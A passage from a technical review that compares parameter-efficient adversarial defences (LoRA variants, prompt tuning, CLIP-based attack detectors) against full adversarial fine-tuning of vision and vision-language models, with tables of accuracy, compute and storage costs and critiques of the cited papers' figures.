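|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 223 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.65 | 76.02 |
| UniAdapter (adapters inside the layers) | 19.5 million | 0.93 | 0.77 | 66.40 | 78.42 |
| AdvLoRA | 2.8 million | 0.94 | 0.85 | 76.12 | 78.75 |
| LoRA | 2.8 million | 0.91 | 0.85 | 57.71 | 76.82 |
| Linear layer after the encoders | 0.5 million | 0.79 | 0.67 | 58.40 | 68.55 |
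| Aurora (updates built from shared factors) | 0.3 million | 1.05 | 1.04 | 65.64 | 77.15 |

The measured times are close to those predicted from the pass count. With three attack steps, the predictions are 0.89 for LoRA and 0.78 for a linear layer, and Ji and colleagues measured 0.91 and 0.79. AdvLoRA takes slightly longer than LoRA because of the clustering. Aurora trains the fewest parameters, but it was the slowest method and used the most memory.

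AdvLoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning on both datasets. Plain LoRA gained nothing from adversarial training on MSCOCO, where a LoRA trained on clean images scored 58.44 under the same attack. The linear layer gained less than one point. The stronger PGD-20 attack lowered AdvLoRA's MSCOCO score only to 75.39.

The clean results are harder to trust. Ji and colleagues give full fine-tuning a score of 71.65 on clean images, lower than its score under attack on either dataset. AdvLoRA scores 79.92 on clean images, slightly below LoRA's 80.02 and the linear layer's 80.86, yet they describe it as the best method on clean images.

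### FullLoRA

Yuan and colleagues compared the weights of an ordinary ViT-B with those of an adversarially trained one. Some of the clearest differences were in the layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers entering each block. LoRA leaves the normalisation weights frozen, so FullLoRA adds a trainable normalisation step before each pair of thin matrices. It also adds this step and the matrices to the first layer, which processes the image squares, and to the final classifier.

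These are the results on CIFAR-10 after 40 epochs of PGD-10 training, with attacks at ε = 8/255 in testing:

| What was trained | Tunable parameters | Hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.15 million | 11.17 | 82.83% | 48.26% |
| FullLoRA | 4.85 million | 8.39 | 87.16% | 46.97% |
| LoRA | 4.72 million | 8.10 | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| First layer only | 0.04 million | 7.42 | 41.14% | 15.13% |

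On ImageNet, FullLoRA took 153 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, compared with 207 hours for full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was about the same, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.17% with FullLoRA and 47.39% with full fine-tuning.

The pass count cannot explain a saving of a quarter, because with ten attack steps it implies that LoRA saves at most 4%, and the extra computation for LoRA's rank-32 matrices would cancel that. A more likely cause is the inefficient code described earlier, which computes weight gradients during the attack and discards them. Full fine-tuning would then need 33F per image and LoRA about 23F, which is 30% less and close to the 27% that Yuan and colleagues measured.

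Training only the first layer uses less than one-hundredth as many parameters as LoRA, but it took just 8% less time.

Reducing the number of image tokens saved more time than reducing the number of parameters. AGAT, an earlier method, discards the tokens that receive the least attention, which reduces the computation in every pass, including those in the attack. It trained all the weights in 5.76 hours, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 42.86%. Combining it with FullLoRA reduced the time to 3.93 hours and the accuracy to 41.03%.

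Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, also with PGD-10 and 40 epochs. Their full fine-tuning reached 87.22% clean accuracy, more than four points higher than in the original test. FullLoRA reached 87.62%, so its advantage on clean images almost disappeared, which suggests that the original full fine-tuning baseline was poorly tuned. Under AutoAttack, FullLoRA was no more robust than plain LoRA (47.14% and 47.25%), and both were slightly less robust than full fine-tuning (48.55%).

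Lv and colleagues list 9.36 million parameters for LoRA at rank 16, about four times what the formula gives, so their modules or their definition of rank may differ from the usual ones.

HyperAT trains a small network that generates LoRA matrices for four adversarial losses, then averages the matrices. It has 18.26 million tunable parameters and reached 50.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. Full fine-tuning reached 49.21% with the best of the four losses. HyperAT gains from combining losses, so its lead does not show that training fewer parameters improves robustness.

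### The few-shot methods for CLIP

AdvCLIP-LoRA uses one perturbation for the whole batch rather than a separate one for each image. It improves this perturbation with 1 to 10 gradient steps, applies it to every image and then updates the low-rank matrices. The next batch starts from the same perturbation. Ghiasvand and colleagues trained with a perturbation limit of 10, presumably meaning 10/255, and tested with PGD-20 at a limit of 2.

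With 16 images per class from ImageNet and a ViT-B/16 model, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on clean images | 73.41% | 5.51% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 1 step | 72.03% | 30.24% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 10 steps | 67.00% | 57.56% |

Sharing the perturbation does not reduce the attack's computation, because every image in the batch still needs a forward and backward pass at each step. AdvCLIP-LoRA also trains LoRA matrices in the text encoder, so the class embeddings change at every update. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the published batch size of 16, this adds an estimated 21F per image. With ten attack steps, the total is about 43F, compared with 23F for full adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder with stored text embeddings.

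DAC-LoRA begins training with weak attacks. At each attack step, it uses a linear approximation to estimate how much more the loss could rise within the perturbation limit. It stops the attack once this estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold drops during training, so early updates need fewer attack steps than later ones. The loss also compares the clean and adversarial embeddings, which adds about 2F per image if gradients flow through both.

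Umrajkar trained on four images per class for 500 updates with a batch size of 128, for a total of 64,000 image presentations. The next table gives averages over four datasets (Caltech101, DTD, Oxford Pets and the action dataset UCF101), calculated from the individual results for ViT-B/16.

| Training, 4 images per class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on clean images | 82.3% | 12.5% |
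| LoRA with a fixed-strength attack | 31.5% | 21.2% |
| DAC-LoRA | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 10 steps | 80.6% | 68.6% |

The fixed-strength attack made training collapse on two datasets. On Oxford Pets, clean accuracy fell to 4.80%.

Two errors in *DAC-LoRA* affect this comparison. The text gives the test limit as 8/255, but the robust accuracies are identical to those listed for 2/255 in a second table, which gives an average of 35.5% at 8/255. The LoRA results on clean images match those of Ghiasvand and colleagues, except that accuracy on Oxford Pets is 80.99% instead of 89.99%, probably a typing mistake. DAC-LoRA seems to improve clean accuracy on Pets by a point when compared with the lower number, but it loses eight points when compared with the higher one.

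The test attack may also be weak. LoRA trained on clean images kept 29% accuracy on Caltech101 at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues found that undefended CLIP kept 0.0% on average at the same limit, though they used a larger model and different datasets. The high scores for AdvCLIP-LoRA need to be confirmed with AutoAttack. Neither few-shot paper compares its method with full adversarial fine-tuning in its main experiments.

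### Work from 2026

Low-rank updates are still a small part of research on CLIP's robustness. In April 2026, Xing and colleagues sorted existing defences into encoder fine-tuning, prompt tuning and test-time methods, with no separate category for LoRA.

Other papers use LoRA elsewhere in a system. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes chatbots whose image encoders are adversarially trained and whose language models are trained with LoRA. *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models* (2026) adds two low-rank branches to an image generator, one for clean and one for adversarial inputs, with a learned balance between them.

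### When LoRA is slower, and when it is faster

Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed LoRA and full fine-tuning on three language models without adversarial attacks, using an A100 GPU and a batch size of 4. The table shows the combined forward and backward times for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | LoRA, 512 tokens | Full, 512 tokens | LoRA, 1,024 tokens | Full, 1,024 tokens |
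|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 93 ms | 64 ms | 139 ms | 107 ms |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 142 ms | 104 ms | 229 ms | 205 ms |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 222 ms | 177 ms | 437 ms | 343 ms |

LoRA was slower in all six comparisons, by 11% to 47%. Most of the delay came from the forward pass, which took 37% to 77% longer. LoRA's backward pass was faster only for TinyLlama with 1,024 tokens, and then by just 2%.

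Ko's explanation is that the GPU processes the thin matrices one after another, in addition to the large frozen ones. These extra multiplications involve little arithmetic, but they run separately and are too small to use the GPU fully. The timings leave out the optimizer step, which is shorter with LoRA. An estimate based on memory reads and writes puts that step at roughly 20 to 27 milliseconds for full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL with Adam on an A100. Including the optimizer step would narrow LoRA's disadvantage but not remove it.

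An attack repeats the delay at every step, unless the program first merges BA into W.

LoRA is more likely to save time on larger models, where memory is the main constraint. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites measurements for LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. At a batch size of 1, full fine-tuning needed about 60 gigabytes of memory, while LoRA needed about 23 and fitted on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. The survey also reports that LoRA was 1.9 times as fast. The pass count can explain a speedup of only 1.5 times, so some of the gain probably came from using less memory.

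Training only the upper layers also saves time in ordinary training. Ko tested this on LLaMA2-7B with PaCA, which trains selected columns of the existing matrices and so adds no multiplications. Training only the top three-quarters of the layers cut the time from 6 hours 4 minutes to 5 hours 16 minutes, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. An attack would shrink this saving too. By the pass count, freezing the lowest quarter of an image encoder saves about 3% of LoRA's computation with three attack steps.

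Total training time also depends on the number of updates. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares how much training LoRA and full fine-tuning need to reach the same result on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. LoRA needed 1.56 times as many updates at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64. Its total computation was still 5% and 15% lower, because without an attack each LoRA update takes about a third less computation. With PGD-3, LoRA saves only 11% per update, so 13% more updates would cancel the saving. Each setting was run only once, and the task involved no attacks, so the ratios could be different for adversarial training.

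### What LoRA still saves

LoRA's memory saving comes mainly from the optimizer, and Ji and colleagues measured a 15% reduction on BLIP. By the earlier byte count, freezing 220 million parameters saves about 3 gigabytes, which would be a 15% reduction if the total were 20 gigabytes.

The largest saving is in storage. At two bytes per number, each further task needs:

| Method | File for each further task | Fully tuned copy of the model |
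|---|---|---|
| FullLoRA, ViT-B | 9.7 MB | 170 MB |
| AdvLoRA, BLIP | 5.6 MB | 446 MB |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, both CLIP encoders | about 1.1 MB | about 300 MB |

For a hundred tasks, FullLoRA would need about 1.1 gigabytes, including one copy of the original model, while a hundred fully tuned copies would need 17 gigabytes. HyperAT can save even more when there are many tasks, because one network of 18.26 million parameters can generate the LoRA matrices for all of them.

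Small adapter files do not always reduce the memory or computation needed to run a model. Merging a LoRA into the weights preserves the model's original speed, but each task in use then needs its own full copy of the model in GPU memory. Keeping the LoRA matrices separate lets tasks share one copy but adds computation to each pass. FullLoRA cannot be merged in the usual way because of its extra normalisation step, although Yuan and colleagues consider the added computation negligible.

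Full fine-tuning can also avoid the storage problem if one robust encoder serves every task. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) takes this approach, as FARE did, and calls separate adversarial fine-tuning for each task costly and unscalable.

LoRA may also preserve more of the pretrained model's abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares it with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. LoRA kept more of the model's performance outside those subjects, but at the usual low ranks it learned them substantially less well and typically needed longer training. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites a similar finding that LoRA changes a language model's word predictions less than full fine-tuning does.

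In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an adversarially trained image model on clean images from new datasets. On Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, training only a linear layer after the encoder preserved the most robustness, with robust accuracy at least 20% higher than any other method, including LoRA. On CIFAR-10, the linear layer had no such advantage, and its clean accuracy was lower.

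## Can a detector be trained with 5% of the parameters and 25% of the epochs?

The 5% figure is correct, but the 25% figure is doubtful, and training was not faster. Both figures come from *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small addition to a frozen CLIP to recognise attacked photographs of faces, and compared it with ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network. The CLIP detector was more accurate, but it took 34.8% longer to train and needs about 43 times as much computation to check an image.

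### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

A detector only labels an image as clean or attacked. If it flags an altered photograph of a dog, the system can reject the photograph or pass it to a person, but it still hasn't identified the dog. An adversarially trained classifier is supposed to label the photograph "dog" despite the alteration.

Detectors also take less compute to train. An engineer can attack a set of images once, store the results and train an ordinary two-class classifier on them, with no new attacks during training. The compute needed to train a detector is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed for adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues compare their detector only with other detectors.

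The two tasks are closer in difficulty than in cost. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that may also reject inputs. It is robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right class or rejects it. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a system could build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects:

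1. Run the system on the altered image. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and use the class of that image.

The search can always succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where the system never gives a wrong class. The search would be far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. If a detector resisted every attack after training on a few thousand images, it could therefore be used to build a robust classifier with equally little data.

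### The design and the reported savings

Zhang and colleagues froze both encoders of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model. They trained an adapter after the image encoder, a text prompt in front of the class names "Clean" and "Adversarial", and a combination of the two. The training set had 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 attacked ones, with 1,000 from each of eight gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and six related methods).

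| Detector | Tunable parameters | Epochs | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 million | 1,000 | 97.92% |
| Adapter | 0.59 million | 572 | 99.82% |
| Prompt | 0.012 million | 270 | 99.49% |
| Adapter and prompt | 0.59 million | 240 | 99.87% |

The parameter counts are plausible for the adapter and the prompt vectors. An adapter that reduces 768 numbers to 384 and expands them again has 589,824 weights, and sixteen prompt vectors contain 12,288 numbers. However, the description of the combined detector also includes an attention layer that links the image and text sides. A standard attention layer of this width would have about 2.4 million parameters, four times the reported total, so the layer must be unusually small or missing from the count.

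The detector also needs the frozen image encoder's 304 million parameters to check an image, 27 times as many as ResNet-18 has.

### Did training last 240 epochs or eight?

Zhang and colleagues list eight epochs and a batch size of 16 in their setup, which gives 625 batches per epoch on 9,999 images. They also say the combined detector's loss settled within 300 batches, less than half an epoch, so it is hard to see why anyone would continue for 240 epochs, or 150,000 batches.

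The column might count batches instead of epochs, but this is a guess. A figure of 240 would fit a loss that settles within 300 batches. The 1,000 for ResNet-18 fits less well, because the combined detector reportedly settled 50% earlier than ResNet-18, which would put ResNet-18 at about 600 batches.

The reported training time doesn't show whether the epoch column is right. If it is, the combined detector took 5.6 times as long per epoch as ResNet-18 (1.348 × 1,000 / 240). If both ran for eight epochs, it took 1.35 times as long per epoch, and there was no saving in epochs.

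### More computation per image

A frozen encoder with an adapter after it needs only a forward pass in training, but for ViT-L/14 that pass takes 77.8 billion multiply-adds, according to timm's model card. A full training step for ResNet-18 takes about 5.4 billion, at three times the 1.81 billion PyTorch lists for a forward pass.

The prompt adds little computation because there are only two class sentences. By the earlier formula, the text encoder adds about 0.03F per image. The combined detector needs about 80 billion multiply-adds per image, 15 times as many as ResNet-18. The next table applies this figure to each interpretation of the training length.

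| Training length | ResNet-18, per training image | Combined detector, per training image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 epochs and 240 epochs | 5.4 trillion | 19 trillion | 3.5 |
| 8 epochs each | 43 billion | 640 billion | 15 |

Even with a quarter of the epochs, the CLIP detector would need 3.5 times as much computation. The measured time rose by much less, probably because loading and augmenting the images takes about the same time for both networks and large matrix multiplications use a GPU more fully.

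All of these runs take little compute. On an A100 at 30% of its peak speed, the arithmetic for the combined detector would take about two minutes for eight epochs and a little over an hour for 240.

Caching embeddings could reduce the computation further. Zhang and colleagues randomly crop, flip and blur the training images, so the encoder has to process each image again in every epoch. If the program stored the embeddings of ten random versions of each image, the encoder would need 10F per image for a 240-epoch run instead of 240F. Training would then take less computation than 1,000 epochs of ResNet-18, although the smaller variety of images might reduce accuracy.

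No saving in training reduces the cost of checking images, and a detector has to check every image that the system receives.

### What did ResNet-18 start from?

CLIP was already pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether ResNet-18 started from pretrained or random weights. A standard ResNet-18 with two outputs has 11.18 million parameters either way, so the parameter count doesn't show which they used.

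If the ResNet-18 started from random weights, the comparison mostly shows that pretraining helps when there are only 10,000 training images. This would be easy to test, because ResNet-18 weights pretrained on ImageNet are freely available. A better test of the small addition to CLIP would compare it with fine-tuning CLIP's whole image encoder on the same faces.

The test set is also unclear. The note under the efficiency results describes 1,999 clean and 8,000 attacked images, the same numbers as in the training set. But the three CLIP accuracies are identical to those Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for a test set of 106,344 images, so the note may be a mistake.

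### Transfer between attacks

The best evidence for the CLIP detector is that it recognises attacks it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on all eight. Leaving aside tests on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a face from recognition systems, accuracy was at least 97.58% for every pair of attacks. These are some of the results:

| Trained on | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, TIFGSM | Accuracy, TIPIM | Macro-F1, TIPIM |
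|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% | 84.39% |
| MIFGSM | 99.72% | 98.72% | 95.19% | 85.96% |
| PGD | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% | 89.12% |
| TIFGSM | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% | 96.69% |
| TIPIM | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% | 98.12% |

Macro-F1 gives each class a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores with equal weight. It is more informative than accuracy here because most of the test images had been attacked. The accuracy and macro-F1 scores together imply that only about 7% were clean, so a detector that flagged every image would be right about 93% of the time.

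The detector did worst when trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM. Judging by its scores, it missed about 6% of the attacked images, which is still good transfer from a single simple attack. But the test included so few clean images that over 40% of the images it labelled clean had been attacked.

Most real systems receive almost entirely clean images, so false alarms matter more. Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. The combined detector, trained on all eight attacks, had an accuracy of 99.87% on seven of them. Identical scores would make sense if most of the errors were false alarms on the same clean images. The false-alarm rate would then be about 1.8%, or 18,000 per million clean images.

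The attacks were also fairly strong, with perturbation limits of 5/255 and 10/255. Larger perturbations are generally easier to detect, and a limit of 1/255 is enough to defeat plain CLIP.

All eight attacks come from one family, and other kinds can be much harder to detect. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that needs no training. It compares each image with ten sentences, such as "An image with noise", and uses 200 clean images to weight the results. They measured AUC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

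| Detector, on Tiny-ImageNet | AUC, FGSM | AUC, PGD | AUC, CW and DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ten sentences | 94–100% | 95–100% | 63–86% |
| Wavelet noise estimate | 94–100% | 87–97% | 50–51% |

The ranges cover four attacked classifiers. CW and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these attacks tend to follow the edges in the image instead of looking like noise. The wavelet method, a classical way to estimate noise, does very well on FGSM without using CLIP. The efficiency comparison uses FGSM, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that a detector is good.

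### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive attack, so their results apply only to attackers who don't try to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attacks designed to evade them and defeated all ten. The detectors that used a second neural network were among the least effective.

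To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, they merged the two into one function with an extra class for "attacked":

> G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes
>
> G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) × the highest Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F(x)ᵢ is the classifier's score for class i before the softmax. Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If the highest classifier score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary attack that pushes G towards a chosen wrong class therefore has to fool both networks.

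One of the detectors caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Against the merged function, Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time, and the average perturbation size rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. An attacker could attack the CLIP detector the same way, because gradients can pass through the adapter and the frozen encoder to the pixels.

Tramèr checked the published results of 14 detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The main reason was that most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks.

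Recent detectors have the same weakness. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a small network on the output of a frozen CLIP. With one CLIP model on CIFAR-10, its AUC under PGD was 98.87% in the standard test and 82.4% when the attack also targeted the detector, though the two tests differed in other ways too. The trained part has only about 52,000 parameters, but the detector runs the image encoder on four versions of every image. It takes 29 milliseconds per image, five times as long as checking the classifier's confidence.

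Training on adaptive attacks helps, but it brings back the computation that detectors normally avoid. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second classifier, called a verifier, to check the first one's answers. At each update, they ran a seven-step attack designed to fool both networks. In tests at ε = 8/255, 51% to 57% of successful attacks got past the verifier, compared with 97% to 100% for four standard detectors. When they left out the adaptive training in one CIFAR-10 run, the share rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The verifier also rejected about 5% of clean images. On two of the three datasets, it let through about 95% of attacks that limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

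By the pass count, training the verifier takes as much computation per image as about 35 forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training. Seven attack steps against the CLIP detector would raise its training computation from about one forward pass per image to 16, not including computation for the classifier that the attack also has to fool. The attacks couldn't be cached because they would have to be recomputed as the adapter changed.

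## Do the cheaper defences reach the same robustness, and from what starting model?

Parameter-efficient defences usually don't reach the robustness of full adversarial fine-tuning, although few studies compare the two directly. When training starts from standard CLIP, prompts give less robustness than full adversarial fine-tuning at ε = 1/255, and a text prompt alone adds almost none. The strongest results for prompts come from encoders that have already had full adversarial fine-tuning.

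LoRA comes closer. In the image-classifier tests described earlier, it finished one to three points behind full adversarial fine-tuning under AutoAttack.

### Five methods on one robust encoder

Li and colleagues tested APT and its competitors on the same frozen ViT-B/32 encoder, already trained with TeCoA on all of ImageNet. The next table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets. In the last row, "all" means 100 images per class for ImageNet.

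| Training images per class | Hand-written prompt (no training) | Visual prompt | Linear layer | APT, shared vectors | APT, class-specific vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
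| All | 33.0 / 10.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

With all the data, the linear layer is the most robust and takes the least computation per image. Li and colleagues conclude that APT has a much better trade-off than the linear layer. This is true of the class-specific prompt, which has 4.5 points more clean accuracy than the linear layer and almost the same robustness. The shared prompt has the same clean accuracy as the linear layer and is 2.7 points less robust, so the conclusion doesn't hold for it.

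The ranking is different with little data. With one image per class, the shared prompt is the only method that clearly improves on the hand-written prompt. The linear layer has to learn every class from scratch, while a prompt starts from the class names.

At ε = 1/255, the top two methods swap places, but the gap between them is tiny. With all the data, class-specific prompts reach 57.1% robust accuracy and the linear layer 56.9%, compared with 32.1% for hand-written prompts.

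The gains shrink under AutoAttack but do not disappear. At ε = 4/255, accuracy is 22.5% with class-specific prompts, 19.7% with shared prompts and 8.6% with hand-written prompts.

Training the prompt on clean images provides some of the improvement without adversarial training of the prompt. Li and colleagues also tried this, using 16 images per class and the same robust encoder. Averaging their results by dataset gives about 13% robust accuracy for these prompts, compared with 20% for adversarially trained prompts and 10% for hand-written ones. Training on clean images therefore provides about three of the ten points gained, without computing any attacks. It also leaves clean accuracy nearly four points higher.

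At ε = 4/255, none of these methods fully recovers the clean accuracy that the encoder lost in becoming robust. Zhou and colleagues report that standard CLIP with hand-written prompts averages 61.9% on the same 11 datasets. The class-specific prompts reach 59.4%, even after training on each dataset. At ε = 1/255, where the encoder lost less accuracy, the class-specific prompts reach 73.5% with all the data.

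The experiment also leaves out full adversarial fine-tuning on each of the 11 datasets, so it shows which small addition works best on a robust encoder, but not how much robustness a user loses by keeping the encoder frozen.

### New kinds of images and new classes

The linear layer loses its lead when the test images look different from the training images. Li and colleagues trained each method on 16 images per class from ImageNet, then tested it on four other collections with the same classes. These are robust accuracies at ε = 4/255:

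| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | ObjectNet (unusual views) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 10.3% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Visual prompt | 11.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Linear layer | 12.9% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| APT, shared vectors | 12.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
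| APT, class-specific vectors | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

On drawings, renditions and unusual views, the linear layer is less robust than a hand-written prompt, which needs no training. Class-specific prompts are worse than hand-written ones on all five collections, so their strong average in the previous table depends on having enough data from the right source.

A shared prompt can classify images into new classes, but a linear layer and class-specific prompts cannot, because they have parameters only for the classes they were trained on. Li and colleagues trained one shared vector on 100 ImageNet images per class and tested it on ImageNet and ten other datasets. Average robust accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.1%. Much of the gain came from Oxford Pets, where robust accuracy rose from 14.3% to 21.9%.

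This transfer may depend on training with many classes. When Chen and colleagues trained APT on half of each dataset's classes, robust accuracy on the other half was lower than with a hand-written prompt.

### What happens without a robust encoder?

Li and colleagues found that APT needs an adversarially trained encoder. With standard CLIP, it either gave no improvement over hand-written prompts or collapsed during training. They also report that visual prompts and linear layers could not effectively make a standard encoder more robust.

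They suggest that these methods have too few tunable parameters to repair such a vulnerable model. The position of the parameters probably matters too. A text prompt or linear layer can only move the boundaries between classes in the space of image embeddings. If an attacker can push a dog photograph's embedding to where cat photographs normally lie, no boundary will classify both correctly. Training the encoder to be robust reduces how far an attacker can move the embedding.

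A visual prompt can change the embeddings, but it may greatly reduce clean accuracy. In an earlier test cited by Li and colleagues, a visual prompt raised the robust accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 from 0% to 16.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.7%.

Wang and colleagues had a similar failure when they adversarially trained LLaVA. Training worked with ΔCLIP as the encoder, but the model failed completely when they started from standard CLIP.

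Wang and colleagues did not freeze the encoder in this experiment, so something else caused the crash. The encoder's learning rate, one-twentieth of the base rate, may have been too low for it to become robust in time, or the attacks may have been too strong at the start. They mention the crash only briefly and give no results from weaker attacks or other learning rates. They also report only these two starting points, so it is unclear whether a FARE encoder, which takes far less computation than ΔCLIP, would have been robust enough.

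Most of the final model's robustness came from its starting encoder. On VQAv2, the test of questions about images, these are the scores under attack at ε = 4/255:

| LLaVA model | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 71.5 | 0.3 |
| FARE encoder | 66.4 | 30.5 |
| ΔCLIP encoder | 74.8 | 59.6 |
| ΔCLIP encoder, then adversarial training of LLaVA at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

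Replacing the FARE encoder with ΔCLIP added 29 points under attack, and the adversarial training of LLaVA added another five.

### Methods that start from standard CLIP

Other researchers do report gains from standard CLIP. Their tests differ in attack strength and in whether the attacker knows the learned prompt:

| Method | Starting encoder | ε in testing | Attack | Does the attack use the learned prompt? |
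|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 and 4/255 | PGD-100 | Yes |
| AMPT | Adversarially trained CLIP | 4/255 | – | Yes |
| Adversarial training of LLaVA | ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 4/255 and 8/255 | Weak attacks, then stronger ones | No learned prompt |
| AdvPT | Standard CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 16/255 | PGD-40 | No |
| FAP | Standard CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | PGD-100 | Yes |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA | Standard CLIP, ViT-B | 2/255 | PGD-20 | No learned prompt |
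| DAC-LoRA | Standard CLIP, ViT-B | 2/255 | PGD-20 | No learned prompt |

The dash marks a missing detail. The two LoRA methods appear to start from a non-robust encoder, because their baselines, which were trained with LoRA on clean images, kept only about 5% to 13% accuracy under attack.

FAP is the best counterexample to the claim that prompts need a robust encoder. Zhou and colleagues trained several kinds of prompt from standard CLIP, using 16 images per class, and averaged the results over the same 11 datasets as Li and colleagues:

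| Prompt, trained from standard CLIP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, no training | 61.9% | 4.3% |
| Text prompt only | 60.7% | 6.4% |
| Visual prompt only | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| Separate tokens inside both encoders | 58.6% | 30.8% |
| FAP | 65.3% | 34.6% |

The text prompt gained only two points of robustness after 200 epochs, which supports the finding of Li and colleagues. The visual prompt was unstable. On Food101, which has 101 classes, its clean accuracy was 1.07%, about the same as guessing.

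FAP succeeds partly because it places tokens inside the first nine layers of each encoder, where they can change how the encoder processes an image. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of layers with tokens, robust accuracy rose from 19.0% with two layers to 58.0% with ten. They label this test's dataset Stanford Cars, but the scores are much closer to their other results for Flowers102, so the label may be wrong.

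### How much does a robust start help?

FAP and APT can be compared at ε = 1/255 because both teams used ViT-B/32, the same 11 datasets and PGD-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Training images per class | FAP, from standard CLIP | APT with shared vectors, from TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written prompt) | 61.9 / 4.3 | 45.2 / 32.1 |
| 1 | 35.4 / 7.9 | 51.3 / 35.1 |
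| 4 | 53.4 / 19.6 | 58.2 / 40.8 |
| 16 | 65.3 / 34.6 | 66.5 / 49.0 |

With 16 images per class, APT and FAP have similar clean accuracy, but APT is 14 points more robust. FAP needs all 16 images to become slightly more robust than the TeCoA encoder was before further training. With one image per class, FAP loses over 26 points of clean accuracy and gains less than four points of robustness.

The methods use different prompts and loss functions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But the prompt design is unlikely to explain APT's lead, since a text prompt alone reached only 6.4% when starting from standard CLIP.

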